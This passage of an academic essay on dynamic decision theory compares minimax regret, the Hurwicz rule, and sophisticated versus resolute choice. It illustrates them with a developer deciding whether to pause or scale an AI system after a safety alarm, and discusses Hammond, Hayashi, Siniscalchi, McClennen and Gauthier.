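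Under the independence principle, if two options have the same payoff in some states, the size of that shared payoff has no bearing on which option is better. It is usually called the sure-thing principle when the states have no probabilities. The Hurwicz rule with an index of 0.5 violates it, since it ranks pausing above scaling if the payoff from silence is 20 under both plans, but scaling above pausing if that payoff is −7.

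The same two requirements rule out rankings that depend on the menu. One tree offers *a*, *b* and *c* at once, while another lets the chooser take *c* or go on to choose between *a* and *b*. Both trees offer the same options, so someone who would pick *a* from all three must also pick *a* when only *a* and *b* remain. A chooser who meets this condition for every menu, and treats ties the same way throughout, must be using a single ranking of all the options.

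Expected utility follows if we also assume continuity, which means that a tiny change in the probabilities cannot cause a jump in behaviour. Hammond has since published a version of the argument about "prerational" choice, which avoids predictably regrettable consequences. This version again implies a complete ranking, independence and a form of the sure-thing principle. With continuity and some further assumptions, it also implies expected utility with no zero probabilities.

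Hammond's trees can include events with known probabilities, which minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule do not use. Huntley and Troffaes (2011), in *Subtree Perfectness, Backward Induction, and Normal-Extensive Form Equivalence*, assume neither probabilities nor numerical payoffs. They ask when the best plans for a whole tree, restricted to a later part of it, are exactly the best plans for that part alone. Apart from a technical condition, this holds if and only if the rule ranks all options in a single order and satisfies a version of the independence principle. The proof that both conditions are necessary uses only two small trees.

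Each of our two rules satisfies one of these conditions and violates the other. The Hurwicz rule scores each option separately, so it has a single ranking, but it violates independence. Minimax regret satisfies independence, because when the only options available are equally good in some state, they all have zero regret there. But it has no single ranking, because the order of two options can depend on a third. This is why news caused the reversal under the Hurwicz rule and the loss of an option caused it under minimax regret.

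In an earlier paper, *Characterizing Factuality in Normal Form Sequential Decision Making* (2009), Huntley and Troffaes wrote that they knew of no non-trivial rule that meets this standard without relying on probability and expected utility, but they left open whether one exists.

The standard is very demanding, however. Almost nobody disputes the principle of discarding any option that another beats in every state, but Huntley and Troffaes show that it also fails the standard if it is the chooser's only rule. In their example, *X* yields −1 in both states, *Y* yields −2 in one state and 2 in the other, and *Z* yields 0 in both. The chooser can take *Z* at once or go on to choose between *X* and *Y*. At the start *Z* beats *X*, so the chooser discards *X*. After the chooser turns down *Z*, only *X* and *Y* remain, and neither beats the other in both states, so *X* is acceptable again.

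Maximin also fails the test, because it can treat two plans as tied at the start and prefer one of them later. So failing does not by itself show that a rule is foolish, but a strict preference for pausing that turns into a strict preference for scaling is a worse failure than a tie that later becomes a preference.

### Whether to blame consequentialism instead

Hammond's theorem shows that several principles cannot all hold, and a defender of the rules can choose which one to drop. Etchart-Vincent restates it in a form that makes the choice clearer. Suppose the chooser has a continuous ranking of all gambles and cares only about the overall probabilities of the outcomes, not how many stages of chance lead to them. If the chooser is also a consequentialist in the earlier sense, dynamic consistency holds exactly when independence does. A chooser who rejects independence can therefore still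 be dynamically consistent by rejecting consequentialism, and Etchart-Vincent concludes that the theorem does not count against everyone who departs from expected utility.

This is logically right, and I don't see how anyone could derive expected utility from dynamic consistency alone. But giving up consequentialism has a drawback. Suppose two developers have just had an alarm and have the same evidence, the same two choices and the same payoffs, but only one of them could have stopped at the start. If both use minimax regret and count the options they once had, that developer pauses and the other scales. It is not obvious why a lost opportunity should change the decision when the payoffs already include everything the developers care about. The rejoinder gives the defender a way to answer the objection, but the defender still has to justify giving up consequentialism.

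### Theorems about news and about menus

Hammond's requirements cover both the arrival of news and the loss of options. Epstein and Le Breton (1993), in *Dynamically Consistent Beliefs must be Bayesian*, consider only news. In their setting, the chooser has a complete and transitive ranking of the options at every point, and the ranking does not depend on which options are available. As Wang (2003) summarises the theorem, a chooser who satisfies all of Savage's axioms for rational choice except the sure-thing principle, and who is also dynamically consistent, must update by Bayes' rule.

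The theorem does not assume the sure-thing principle, but Hayashi explains that the principle follows from requiring that there be no reversal, whatever event the chooser might learn about. This is why Halpern and Leung can describe the theorem as showing that only expected utility maximisers avoid reversals.

A developer that has settled in advance which tests it will run needs to be consistent only about the results those tests can give, not "whatever event" it might learn. Epstein and Schneider (2003) fix the sequence of possible news in this way, and a chooser with a suitable set of probabilities can then stay consistent without maximising expected utility.

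Regret rules raise a separate difficulty for the theorem. If the menu never changes, so that forgone options still count, a regret rule fits Epstein and Le Breton's setting. But Halpern and Leung show that it violates one of the theorem's axioms. The axiom requires that if a chooser finds a bet on one event at least as good as a bet on another for one pair of prizes, the same must hold for any other pair, as long as winning is better than losing. The rationale is that the choice should depend on which event the chooser thinks more likely, not on the size of the prizes.

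In Halpern and Leung's counterexample, the chooser minimises the largest expected regret. The best payoffs on the menu in states 1, 2 and 3 are 20, 23 and 20, and the payoff in state 3 is 5 whichever bet the chooser takes. The probabilities of the three states are either (0.25, 0.75, 0), (0, 0, 1) or (0.25, 0, 0.75).

| Prize for winning | Prize for losing | Largest expected regret, bet on state 1 | Largest expected regret, bet on state 2 |
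|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 15 | 15 |
| 20 | 1 | 16.5 | 16 |

The chooser is indifferent between the bets on state 1 and state 2 when the prizes are smaller, but strictly prefers the bet on state 2 when they are larger. This change violates the axiom, so Epstein and Le Breton's theorem does not apply.

Plain minimax regret, which uses no odds, can violate the axiom in the same way. Suppose the best payoffs on a fixed menu are 10, 8 and 7 in states 1, 2 and 3, and one bet is on "state 1 or 3" while another is on "state 1 or 2". With prizes of 5 for winning and 4 for losing, both bets have a largest regret of 5, so the rule is indifferent between them. With prizes of 7 and 1, the largest regret is 7 for the first bet and 6 for the second, so the rule prefers the second.

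But this escape covers only choosers who keep forgone options on the menu. In the pause example, the developer reversed only when it had dropped the option to stop, so the escape does not apply to that reversal. Nor does it help the Hurwicz rule, whose rankings don't depend on the menu and reverse because of the news alone.

Hayashi's impossibility result covers the developer whose menu shrinks. It assumes consequentialism throughout and requires the chooser's successive selves to agree both when news arrives and when options disappear. Hayashi shows that whenever an option *f* is best in one set but not in a smaller set containing it, one can construct a two-stage problem, like the one with *f*, *g* and *h*, in which the chooser reverses. Full consistency therefore requires that whatever is best in a set remain best in any smaller set containing it. Hayashi proves this for any way of choosing,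 whether or not it involves regret.

Hayashi shows that choosers who do respond to regret can be fully consistent only if they maximise expected utility, with Bayesian updating, from the second stage onwards. Regret can still matter at the first stage, but only with respect to the news due before the second. This exception disappears if the chooser learns nothing between the first two stages, and one can always add a stage at which nothing is learned.

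I think this settles the matter for a consequentialist, since no adjustment to how regret is calculated can save a rule that lets the menu affect the choice. But Hayashi does not conclude that such rules are worthless. A chooser may be consistent when news arrives but not when options are lost, and Hayashi thinks this partial consistency is worth having in its own right. Minimax regret has it, because with a fixed menu, news alone never reverses a strict preference.

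### The dispute over ambiguity

Economists also had a wider dispute over *ambiguity*, the situation of a chooser who does not know the odds. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) criticized the many models that treat a dislike of ambiguity as rational. *Economics and Philosophy* published the critique in a 2009 special issue, and the editors expected it to stimulate a fruitful debate (Bonanno and colleagues, *Introduction to the Special Issue of Economics and Philosophy on Ambiguity Aversion*).

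The models start from an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportions. One ball is drawn. Many people would rather win a prize if the ball is black than if it is red, but would also rather win if it is red or yellow than if it is black or yellow. No single assignment of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first implies that black is more likely than red and the second implies the reverse.

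Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept a test of rationality proposed by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, under which a choice is rational if the chooser does not regret it after someone explains it to them. They argue that Ellsberg's choices fail this test when the decision has more than one stage. In their main example, a person decides whether to pay a fee to win a prize if the ball is yellow. She then learns whether it is yellow, and if it is not, she bets on black or red. Someone with Ellsberg's preferences plans to bet on black if she has not paid and on red if she has. If she follows this plan, her bet depends on money she has already spent, even though the fee affects neither what she has learned nor what she can now win.

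This chooser is dynamically consistent, so the critique extends beyond reversals. Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that every other way of handling the conflict also has an absurd result. Naive choosers make dominated choices, as in the example of the fee for pausing. Sophisticated choosers may turn down free information. Choosers who adjust their updating to avoid a reversal change their beliefs for reasons other than the facts. A person might accept one of these results, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein think most economists would find all of them unacceptable.

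Al-Najjar and Weinstein expressly exclude minimax regret from their criticism. The plain Hurwicz rule does not show the pattern they criticise, because it is indifferent between all four of Ellsberg's bets, which have the same best and worst payoffs. The version with a range of probabilities does show it if the optimism index is below 0.5. With a prize of 10, a bet on black is worth 3.33 whatever the odds, while a bet on red is worth between 0 and 6.67, so a chooser with an index below 0.5 will prefer black. The same chooser will prefer "red or yellow", which is worth 6.67 for certain, to "black or yellow", which is worth between 3.33 and 10.

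The sunk-cost complaint also applies to models other than those it was aimed at. A Hurwicz developer that sticks to its plan will pause if the payoff without an alarm would have been 20, and scale if it would have been −7, even though the alarm has already sounded. Anyone who finds the bettor's behaviour absurd should find this absurd too.

In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, a reply to the critique, Nehring (2009) concedes that the models do not explain Ellsberg's choices as rational responses to ambiguity, but argues that a rational chooser who does not know the odds should aim for robustness instead of trying to avoid ambiguity. Robust choice depends on the context, and Nehring thinks it can legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. This defends minimax regret better than it defends the Hurwicz rule, because minimax regret violates the condition that the menu of available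 options should not matter. But it does not answer the sure-loss argument, since a naive developer who chooses robustly at each stage can still pay for a pause it will not use. Other defenders of the models have objected that Ellsberg's bets are a poor guide to why a reasonable person might want to allow for unknown odds.

The critics' advice to maximise expected utility requires choosing a probability. In the pause example, an expected utility maximiser that puts the probability of real danger after an alarm at 0.4 plans to scale and scales, and one that puts it at 0.7 plans to pause and pauses. Both satisfy the conditions of every theorem in this section, and the theorems don't help in choosing between them. Maximising expected utility also tends to produce all-or-nothing choices. Hayashi considers an investment that gains $a$ in one state and loses $b$ in the other, and that can be taken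 in any fraction. An expected utility maximiser almost always takes all of it or none. A maximin chooser takes none, however large the gain. A minimax regret chooser takes the fraction $a/(a+b)$, which is three-quarters when the gain is 3 and the loss is 1.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein themselves call the question of where beliefs come from important, and say only that someone may one day answer it satisfactorily.

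## The view that the chooser should foresee the reversal

The developer that paid for a pause and then scaled wasted its money because it wrongly expected to pause. It could have avoided the mistake by working out in advance what its rule would favour after an alarm. Under *sophisticated choice*, the chooser predicts its later choices and picks the best of the plans it will carry out.

The chooser begins with the last stage. For each final choice that might arise, it works out which option the rule will select, given the states and options that will remain, and eliminates every plan that prescribes a different one. It then moves back one stage, applies the rule to the remaining plans, and repeats this until it reaches the present. Decision theorists call this *backward induction*. A plan that survives is *achievable*, meaning that the chooser's later selves will follow it.

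In the pause example, the last choice comes after an alarm, when both rules favour scaling. The developer therefore eliminates the plan to pause.

| Plan | Achievable? | Largest regret | Hurwicz score, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | Yes | 20 | 0 |
| Build and always scale | Yes | 16 | 2 |
| Build and pause on alarm | No | 11 | 6.5 |

Both rules pick always scaling from the two plans left. A naive developer ends up building and scaling too, so foresight doesn't change what happens after an alarm. It only saves the developer from spending money on a pause that would never happen.

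Foresight makes more difference when the payoff from success is lower. Suppose the payoff after reassuring evidence is 12 instead of 20. Both rules still rank the plan to pause first. Its largest regret is 11, against 12 for stopping and 16 for always scaling, and its Hurwicz score is 2.5, against 0 and −2. After an alarm, however, both rules favour scaling, so a naive developer builds and then scales. A sophisticated developer never builds, because always scaling is the only building plan it would carry out, and both rules rank that below stopping.

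Hammond's potential addict is in the same position. Lotito explains in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* that a sophisticated person foresees that they would not stop after starting, so they do not start.

### What a binding device is worth

A sophisticated developer has reason to adopt a device that would force it to pause after an alarm, whatever it then preferred. Suppose the device lowers the payoff by $c$ in every state. Building with the device pays $20-c$ if the evidence is reassuring and $-7-c$ after any alarm, so its largest regret is $11+c$ and its Hurwicz score is $6.5-c$. The alternative, always scaling, has a largest regret of 16 and a score of 2. The developer therefore adopts the device if $c$ is below 5 under minimax regret, or below 4.5 under the Hurwicz rule.

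These amounts are also the most that the naive developer would pay to prepare for a pause, since both developers compare the same payoffs. But the sophisticated developer pays only if the device will hold.

The device need not be very strong. Suppose it lowers the developer's payoff by $e$ only if the developer scales after an alarm. Scaling then yields $4-e$ or $-16-e$, while pausing still yields −7. The largest regret is $9+e$ for scaling and $11-e$ for pausing, and the Hurwicz scores are $-6-e$ and −7, respectively. Under both rules, the developer scales if $e$ is below 1 and pauses if it is above 1. The developer would give up almost 5 at the start for a device that works, but a penalty below 1 would not stop it from scaling after an alarm.

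A commitment device can also lead a developer to build when it otherwise would not. If reassuring evidence is worth only 12, the sophisticated developer stops at the start without a device. With one, it builds and pauses if the evidence is alarming, provided the device lowers its payoff by less than 1 under minimax regret or less than 2.5 under the Hurwicz rule.

### One chooser or a series of selves

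Strotz proposed this approach in the 1955 paper that described the inconsistency of changing tastes. He called it *consistent planning*, and Hammond later called it *sophisticated choice*. Both wrote about choices without uncertainty.

Consistent planning adds a rule for ties to backward induction. If the chooser will be indifferent between two options at a later stage, it may count on taking the one it prefers at the previous stage. In the pause example, with the original 20 for reassuring evidence, scaling and pausing tie after an alarm if pausing loses exactly 6. At the start, the developer prefers the plan to pause after an alarm, so it can adopt that plan and expect to follow it.

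Economists have usually described consistent planning as a game that a person plays against their own later selves. Strotz wrote that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals". In Hayashi's model of regret, the present self treats the later selves as other people whose behaviour it knows but cannot control. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray 2013) describes the resulting plan as what game theory predicts if the selves do not cooperate, which makes it a credible forecast of what they will do. It is less clear why a developer with one set of aims should reason like a group of rivals, or whose interests should count when the selves disagree.

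In *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, Siniscalchi (2010) gives the chooser a single ranking at the start instead of separate selves. The ranking covers plans and also whole decision trees, including the choices they leave open.

In the main example, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are amber and the rest are blue or green in unknown proportions. One ball is drawn, and the chooser wins 1 if it is green. If it is not green, she learns this and then chooses a bet that pays 1 on either amber or blue. She judges each option by its worst expected payoff. At the start, planning to bet on blue is worth 2/3, because 60 of the balls are blue or green. Planning to bet on amber is worth only 1/3, because there may be no green balls. After learning that the ball is not green, she prefers amber, whose chance is at least 1/3, to blue, whose chance may be 0.

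If she foresees this, she will value the tree with both bets open at 1/3, the same as a tree with only the amber bet, and a tree with only the blue bet at 2/3. These rankings show her foresight before she makes any choice, since she would rather lose the option of betting on amber and gains nothing from the option of betting on blue.

Siniscalchi then proves a general result. Suppose the chooser has a complete and transitive ranking of plans at every point. The chooser values each tree exactly as highly as the plan that consistent planning selects from it if and only if its ranking of trees is also complete and transitive and meets three conditions:

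- Removing a later option that the chooser will strictly reject does not change the value of the tree.
- If the chooser will be indifferent between all its options at the next stage, it values the tree as if it could settle that choice now.
- Adding an option at the current stage that the chooser ranks below those it already has does not change the value of the tree.

A further theorem shows how to work out the chooser's later preferences from its initial ranking of decision trees. Consistent planning can therefore describe what one person wants at the start. It does not restrict how that person ranks plans, and in particular does not require the sure-thing principle, so a developer that follows the Hurwicz rule can use it.

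The theorem does not show that a chooser ought to be sophisticated, because its first condition already assumes foresight. Siniscalchi also acknowledges that people may be wrong about their later preferences. The first condition must exclude ties. If it applied when the chooser was indifferent between the options it kept and those it removed, then for a very broad class of preferences the sure-thing principle would follow and reversals would be impossible.

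### Whether unachievable plans count towards regret

The theorem assumes that the ranking of plans does not depend on the menu, so it does not cover minimax regret. A sophisticated chooser who uses minimax regret has to decide whether a plan it will not carry out still belongs on the menu.

In Hayashi's account, the chooser first works out what its later selves will do after each present action, and then measures regret only against the results of those actions. This excludes both plans that its later selves would not carry out and options it has already forgone. Halpern and Leung treat these two exclusions separately, which gives four possible menus, depending on whether the chooser counts forgone options and whether it counts unachievable plans. In their example about when governments should act on climate change, each menu leads to a different plan. Ignoring forgone options makes the chooser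 willing to wait longer, because waiting leaves fewer alternatives to regret.

In the pause example, it makes no difference whether the planned pause is an option at the start, because another option does at least as well in every state. Always scaling does just as well if the evidence is reassuring and better in a false alarm, and stopping does better if the danger is real.

In Halpern and Leung's paper, a student has two days before an exam of unknown difficulty. She would like to play on the first day and study on the second, but she foresees that she would play on the second day too. Her choice depends on whether she measures regret against this plan, which she cannot stick to. If she counts only achievable plans, the largest regret is 50 for studying on both days and 60 for playing on both, so she studies. If she also counts the unachievable plan, the largest regret for studying on both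 days rises to 70, so she plays on both, even though she predicted her own behaviour correctly.

Halpern and Leung describe the second student as sophisticated enough to foresee her reversal, but not enough to stop regretting the plan it rules out. An advantage of leaving out unachievable plans is that adding or removing a plan nobody will follow cannot change the choice. Still, Halpern and Leung regard the example as a warning that someone could justify almost any decision by inventing irrelevant alternatives.

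Regret also makes backward induction harder. Hayashi (2009), in *Stopping with anticipated regret*, studies a chooser who must decide when to stop a gamble. Passing up the chance to stop now can change when the chooser will want to stop later, so the standard method of assigning a single value to each later stage and working backward does not generally succeed. Hayashi still finds a fairly simple formula for the sophisticated strategy.

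A chooser with vaguer beliefs may therefore gamble for longer. A chooser who dislikes ambiguity and looks only at the worst expected payoff tends to stop sooner when their beliefs are vaguer.

In the pause example, suppose that after an alarm the developer's best estimate of the probability of real danger is 0.6. It puts some weight on this estimate and allows any probability for the remaining weight. If it minimises its largest expected regret, it pauses when the estimate has more than two-thirds of the weight and scales when it has less. A developer that maximises its worst expected payoff pauses in both cases. Under a regret rule, doubt about the estimate can be a reason to continue, because the benefits missed by pausing for a false alarm then count for more.

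### Dominated plans and refused tests

Sophisticated choice avoids the sure loss that a naive developer suffers, but it can lead to a plan that is worse in every state than another plan available at the start. Jaffray gives an example with an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The chooser can take a ticket that pays 1, plus 100 if a fair coin lands heads and the ball is black, or lands tails and the ball is yellow. Or she can wait for the coin. After heads, she can choose a bet that pays 100 if the ball is red, or one that pays 2, plus 100 if the ball is black. After tails, she has the same choice with yellow in place of black.

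The ticket is worth 34.3, because the coin makes the chance of winning exactly one-third. The best plan is to wait, then bet on black after heads and yellow after tails, which always pays 1 more than the ticket. But because she does not know how many balls are black or yellow, she gives each colour a weight of only, say, 0.2. After heads, she would value the bet on black at 22 and the bet on red at 33.3, so she would choose red. She would also choose red after tails. Foreseeing this, she values waiting at only 33.3 and takes the ticket.

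The same kind of foresight can make a chooser refuse free information. Suppose a developer that has built its system can skip the safety test. If it pauses without a test, it keeps a working system of the current size, which is worth 12 if the test would have been reassuring and −7 if it would have raised an alarm. The other payoffs are those of the original pause example, and the developer uses the Hurwicz rule with an index of 0.5.

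| Plan after building | Reassuring evidence | False alarm | Alarm with real danger | Hurwicz score | Achievable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test, and pause on alarm | 20 | −7 | −7 | 6.5 | No |
| Test, and scale anyway | 20 | 4 | −16 | 2 | Yes |
| Skip the test, and scale | 20 | 4 | −16 | 2 | No |
| Skip the test, and pause | 12 | −7 | −7 | 2.5 | Yes |

If the developer runs the test, it will scale whatever the result. If it skips the test, no news will change its ranking, so it will pause. It therefore skips the test, and would accept a loss of up to 0.5 to prevent anyone from running it. But the best plan with a test does at least as well in every state as skipping the test and pausing, and 8 better if the evidence is reassuring. If the developer accepts a loss to avoid the test, it ends up worse off in every state than under a plan it could have chosen.

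Minimax regret gives no reason to refuse this test, because the developer would scale with or without it. But the rule can lead someone to refuse information in other cases. One such case adds a third state to Hayashi's example of *f*, *g* and *h*, in which *f* pays 10 and the others pay nothing. Someone who has turned down *h* will choose *f* if she learns nothing more. If she learns whether the third state holds, she will choose *f* if it does and *g* if it does not. At the start, the largest regret is 3 without this information and 4 with it, so she would pay up to 1 to avoid learning it.

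This does not mean that minimax regret generally undervalues information. Halpern and Leung describe a delivery robot that has dropped its cupcakes and can continue, go back or stop to count the broken ones. Counting lowers its payoff by 4,999, but the rule selects it because either of the other choices could leave the robot 10,000 worse off than the best choice. The robot has no reason to avoid the information, because it will act on it as planned.

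### Whether the demand for commitment is reasonable

Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider it irrational to refuse free information, and Jaffray considers any method of choice faulty if it makes a chooser willing to pay to remain ignorant. The argument is that information can only add to a chooser's options, since anyone who receives it can ignore it.

Siniscalchi replies that a chooser who would reverse her plan after hearing the news is not free to ignore it. Without the news, she can keep to one course of action because nothing will tempt her to change it. Once she hears it, she can respond to what she learns, but only in the way she will then prefer. She therefore has to weigh the information against the loss of commitment.

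In Siniscalchi's illustration, a person can win a prize by guessing which of two outcomes has occurred, and may first see a signal. She does not know which outcome is more likely, and she judges each guess by its worst expected payoff. With a prize of 100 and a signal that is right 80 per cent of the time under all the odds she considers, seeing the signal is worth 70 if she can commit in advance to following it. If she cannot, it is worth only 10, because for either signal, some of the odds she considers imply that it is certainly wrong, so after seeing it she will bet against it.

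The same reasoning supports paying for a binding device or asking someone else to remove an option. If a policy removed the amber bet in the urn example, the chooser would welcome it at the start, even knowing she would later resent it. Because the theorem describes one person with one initial ranking, Siniscalchi sees no problem with using that ranking to judge what is good for her.

This is a good defence of the person who foresees a reversal, but a weaker defence of the rule that causes it. Refusing the test is sensible if the developer really will scale after an alarm, but an expected utility maximiser with the same payoffs would never need to refuse the test or pay for a commitment device. The dominated plan also remains a problem for the rule, because only the developer's own later preference prevents it from doing better.

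Halpern and Leung add another reason for avoiding information, which applies only to regret. People may feel more regret if they learn how their other options would have turned out, so someone who wants to avoid that feeling has a reason not to find out. But this explains a dislike of finding out afterwards better than it explains a developer's refusal to test a system before deciding what to do with it.

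An outsider who cared only about avoiding real danger might be glad that the Hurwicz developer refused the test, because it would pause without the test but scale after an alarm. But a developer that could make a binding commitment to pause after an alarm would protect the outsider equally well, and it could run the test and keep the full benefit of any reassuring result.

The advice to foresee one's reversals also becomes harder to follow as the number of stages grows. The pause example has one alarm and one later choice, but a developer with many checkpoints would have to predict its choice at every one before settling the first. *Boundedly rational backward induction* (Ke 2019) models a chooser who looks ahead perfectly for only a fixed number of stages, makes a rough estimate of what lies beyond, and revises the plan as later stages come within that range. Such a developer could foresee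 its response to the next alarm and still adopt a plan that it would abandon several alarms later.

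## The view that the chooser should keep to the plan

A sophisticated developer ranks the plan to pause highest but gives it up because it predicts that it would not carry it out. A resolute developer adopts the plan and pauses when the alarm sounds, because that was the best plan at the start. It does so even though minimax regret, applied afresh at that point, still favors scaling, which has a largest regret of 9, over pausing, which has a largest regret of 11.

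The philosopher Edward McClennen named this approach. In the chapter *Connections* of *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), he presents it specifically as the answer for a person whose way of judging options conflicts with expected utility and who therefore risks dynamic inconsistency.

In Lotito's main example, a woman prefers \$2,400 for certain to a 33-in-34 chance of \$2,500, but prefers a 33 per cent chance of \$2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of \$2,400. She can take a ticket that has a 34 per cent chance of paying \$2,401 and otherwise pays \$1. Or she can enter a lottery that pays nothing 66 per cent of the time and otherwise lets her choose between the certain \$2,400 and the 33-in-34 gamble. Her best plan is to enter and then gamble, which gives her the 33 per cent chance of \$2,500.

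If she is naive, she enters with this plan but takes the certain \$2,400 when she gets the choice, so she has the same odds as with the ticket but gets \$1 less whatever the result. If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and takes the ticket. She gets the prospect she ranked first only if she is resolute.

A resolute chooser must give up consequentialism, which McClennen calls *separability*, and so has to explain why the rest of the decision tree still matters.

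### Risks already borne

The economist Mark Machina gives the best-known explanation in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). He attributes the reversal to "snipping" the tree, which means cutting away everything except the current choice and what can follow it, then applying the old preferences to the remainder. This causes no problem for an expected utility maximiser. But for anyone whose valuation of one branch depends on the others, cutting them off changes what is being judged. Lotito quotes him as saying that a risk that did not materialise is gone in the sense of "consumed", not irrelevant.

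In the pause example, a developer that follows Machina and uses the Hurwicz rule still includes the payoff of 20 in its calculation after the alarm has ruled it out. One that uses minimax regret still includes stopping in its menu of options after it can no longer stop. Both rank the plans as they did at the start, so both pause.

A developer that behaves like this might want to scale and hold itself to the plan by willpower. Or its preferences might already take account of the risk it has run, in which case it wants to pause and needs no willpower. Lotito treats McClennen's and Machina's choosers as the same kind of agent because they make the same choices, but the difference matters for whether pausing is reasonable. Jaffray (1999), in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*, distinguishes them by defining a preference as what a person would choose if the decision stood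 alone. On that definition, a resolute chooser's behaviour takes account of the past but their preferences do not.

A preference that takes account of the past is sometimes plainly sensible. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson discuss the economist Peter Diamond's example of someone who has one indivisible good to give to either Robbie or Bobbie. Tossing a coin seems better than picking one of them, because it gives both a chance. If the coin favours Bobbie, someone who snipped the tree would face the original choice again and have to toss again, and so on forever. But Robbie has had his chance, and giving the good to Bobbie takes no willpower. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that people who value chances in this way can violate the separability conditions of expected utility without being dynamically inconsistent.

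It is harder to tell such a story about the Hurwicz developer. Nobody was owed the 20 that it would have received after reassuring evidence, and if the payoffs cover everything it cares about, the 20 is just something that did not happen. Machina shows that the developer can pause without contradicting itself, but this does not give it a reason to pause. A developer using minimax regret has more of a reason. If it scales into real danger, it will have lost 16 compared with never having built, and this remains true when stopping is no longer possible. People who care about regret usually care about this kind.

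### Resolute choice under the Hurwicz rule

Jaffray and Jeleva (2007), in *Information Processing under Imprecise Risk with the Hurwicz criterion*, study a chooser who scores every plan at the start and then enforces the best one. They use the version of the Hurwicz rule for a range of probabilities. Their index weights the worst case, so the figures below convert it to an optimism index.

Keeping to the plan does not always lead to the more cautious choice. Suppose a person weights the best and worst outcomes equally, and reaches a second choice only if some event happens, getting nothing otherwise. The second choice is between a bold option, which pays 0 or 25, and a cautious one, which pays 10 or 20. At the start the bold plan is better, because the worst case is 0 under both plans and 25 beats 20. At the second choice the cautious option is better, because its best and worst outcomes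 average 15, while the bold option's average 12.5. A resolute person still takes the bold option, which is the opposite of what happens in the pause example.

Jaffray and Jeleva then ask whether someone who never revises a plan can learn from evidence. An urn has one of two known proportions of red balls. The chooser will see a number of draws, each ball going back into the urn, and can then bet that the next ball will be red. Before the first draw, they must settle which results will lead them to bet. Writing $k$ for the number of red balls in $n$ draws, the best rule is to bet when

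$$\frac{k}{n}\ \ge\ L+\frac{R}{n},$$

where $L$ depends only on the two proportions and the optimism index appears only in $R$. As the sample grows, the index matters less and less.

Suppose the proportion is 30 or 70 per cent and the stake is half the prize. After 10 draws, a chooser with an optimism index of 0.1 bets if at least 7 balls were red, and one with an index of 0.9 bets if at least 4 were. After 100 draws, the thresholds are 52 and 49.

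If someone instead applies the rule afresh after the draws, the best and worst cases for the next ball never change, because no sample rules out either proportion. With an index of 0.1, this person refuses the bet even after 100 red balls in a row. For a developer that has to act on many test results, this is a better argument for settling the plan in advance than any in the pause example.

But the good behaviour comes from the form of $R$, which, as Jaffray and Jeleva point out, closely resembles the term in the corresponding Bayesian formula. The match is exact if the optimism index is used as the prior probability of the higher proportion. In this problem, then, a resolute Hurwicz chooser with an index of 0.1 bets exactly like an expected utility maximiser who starts out 90 per cent sure that the proportion is 30 per cent, even though the rule was meant for people who would rather not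 name such a probability.

They also ask how far outcomes that never happened can influence a resolute chooser. A man rents a car for a year under a contract that makes him pay a deductible, the first part of any loss. The next year he buys a car and can insure it fully for 4,000 against a loss of 40,000. All he knows about the chance of a loss in either year is that it lies between 1 and 70 per cent. If the first year passes without an accident, can the deductible he never had to pay affect whether he now buys insurance?

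The man's earlier choice of deductible can affect whether he insures after a year without an accident, but only if his optimism index is between about 0.67 and 0.78. Below this range he always insures, and above it he never does. In the upper part of the range he insures only if the deductible was high. In the lower part he insures if it was low or high, but not if it was in between. Jaffray and Jeleva conclude that the influence is limited and does not lead to counter-intuitive decisions, though the pattern in the lower part of the range would be hard to explain.

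The influence is much wider in the pause example. At any index between 0.45 and 1, the payoff that reassuring evidence would have brought can determine what a resolute developer does after an alarm. With an index of 0.5, the developer pauses if that payoff would have been above −5 and scales if it would have been below.

### Whether the later developer has a reason to pause

Critics of resolute choice often accuse it of rule-worship, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's charge against some moral theories that they follow a rule even where breaking it would do more good. In the AI case, the objection is that once the alarm has sounded, scaling looks better by the developer's own rule, and its only reason to pause is that it once planned to. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Practical Rationality and Preference*, a collection of essays on the philosopher David Gauthier,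 Derek Parfit used a series of examples to make a similar argument, that it can be rational to acquire a disposition without its being rational to act on it every time.

McClennen answers that a plan must be defensible both when a person makes it and when they have to act on it, as *McClennen on Resolute Choice* explains. He does not ask anyone to follow a plan merely because adopting it was useful. A plan can be defensible at both times because planning saves resources that the person values both then and later.

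In the pause example, this works only if the developer would otherwise have accepted a loss to bind itself. Suppose a device that forces a pause lowers the payoff by 3 in every state. A sophisticated developer uses it under either rule and ends up with −10 after an alarm, while a resolute developer ends up with −7. Both the earlier and the later developer can see that resolve achieves the same pause without that loss.

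If no such device exists, a sophisticated developer scales. Both rules prefer scaling after the alarm, so the plan fails McClennen's test at the time of action. Even where a device was available, a critic can say that the developer already has the saving of 3 and may as well scale now. McClennen's side can reply that a developer known to reason this way could never have relied on its own resolve and would have had to buy the device.

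Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, builds his account on the same kind of reply. Two farmers each need help with a harvest, one next week and the other a week later. The first would like to promise help in return, but he is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so when his turn comes, helping will take work and bring him no benefit. If he expects to act on his interests at that time, he cannot sincerely promise, so he gets no help and both harvest alone. Gauthier concludes that the farmer should take his reasons from the best whole course of action he can choose, which includes returning the favour.

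Threats are a problem for this idea, because a person can benefit from threatening something that would be disastrous to carry out. Gauthier therefore adds the condition that carrying out the plan must leave the person better off than if they had never adopted it. The farmer meets this condition, since helping after being helped is better than harvesting alone, but someone whose threat has failed does not, since carrying it out would leave them worse off than if they had never made it.

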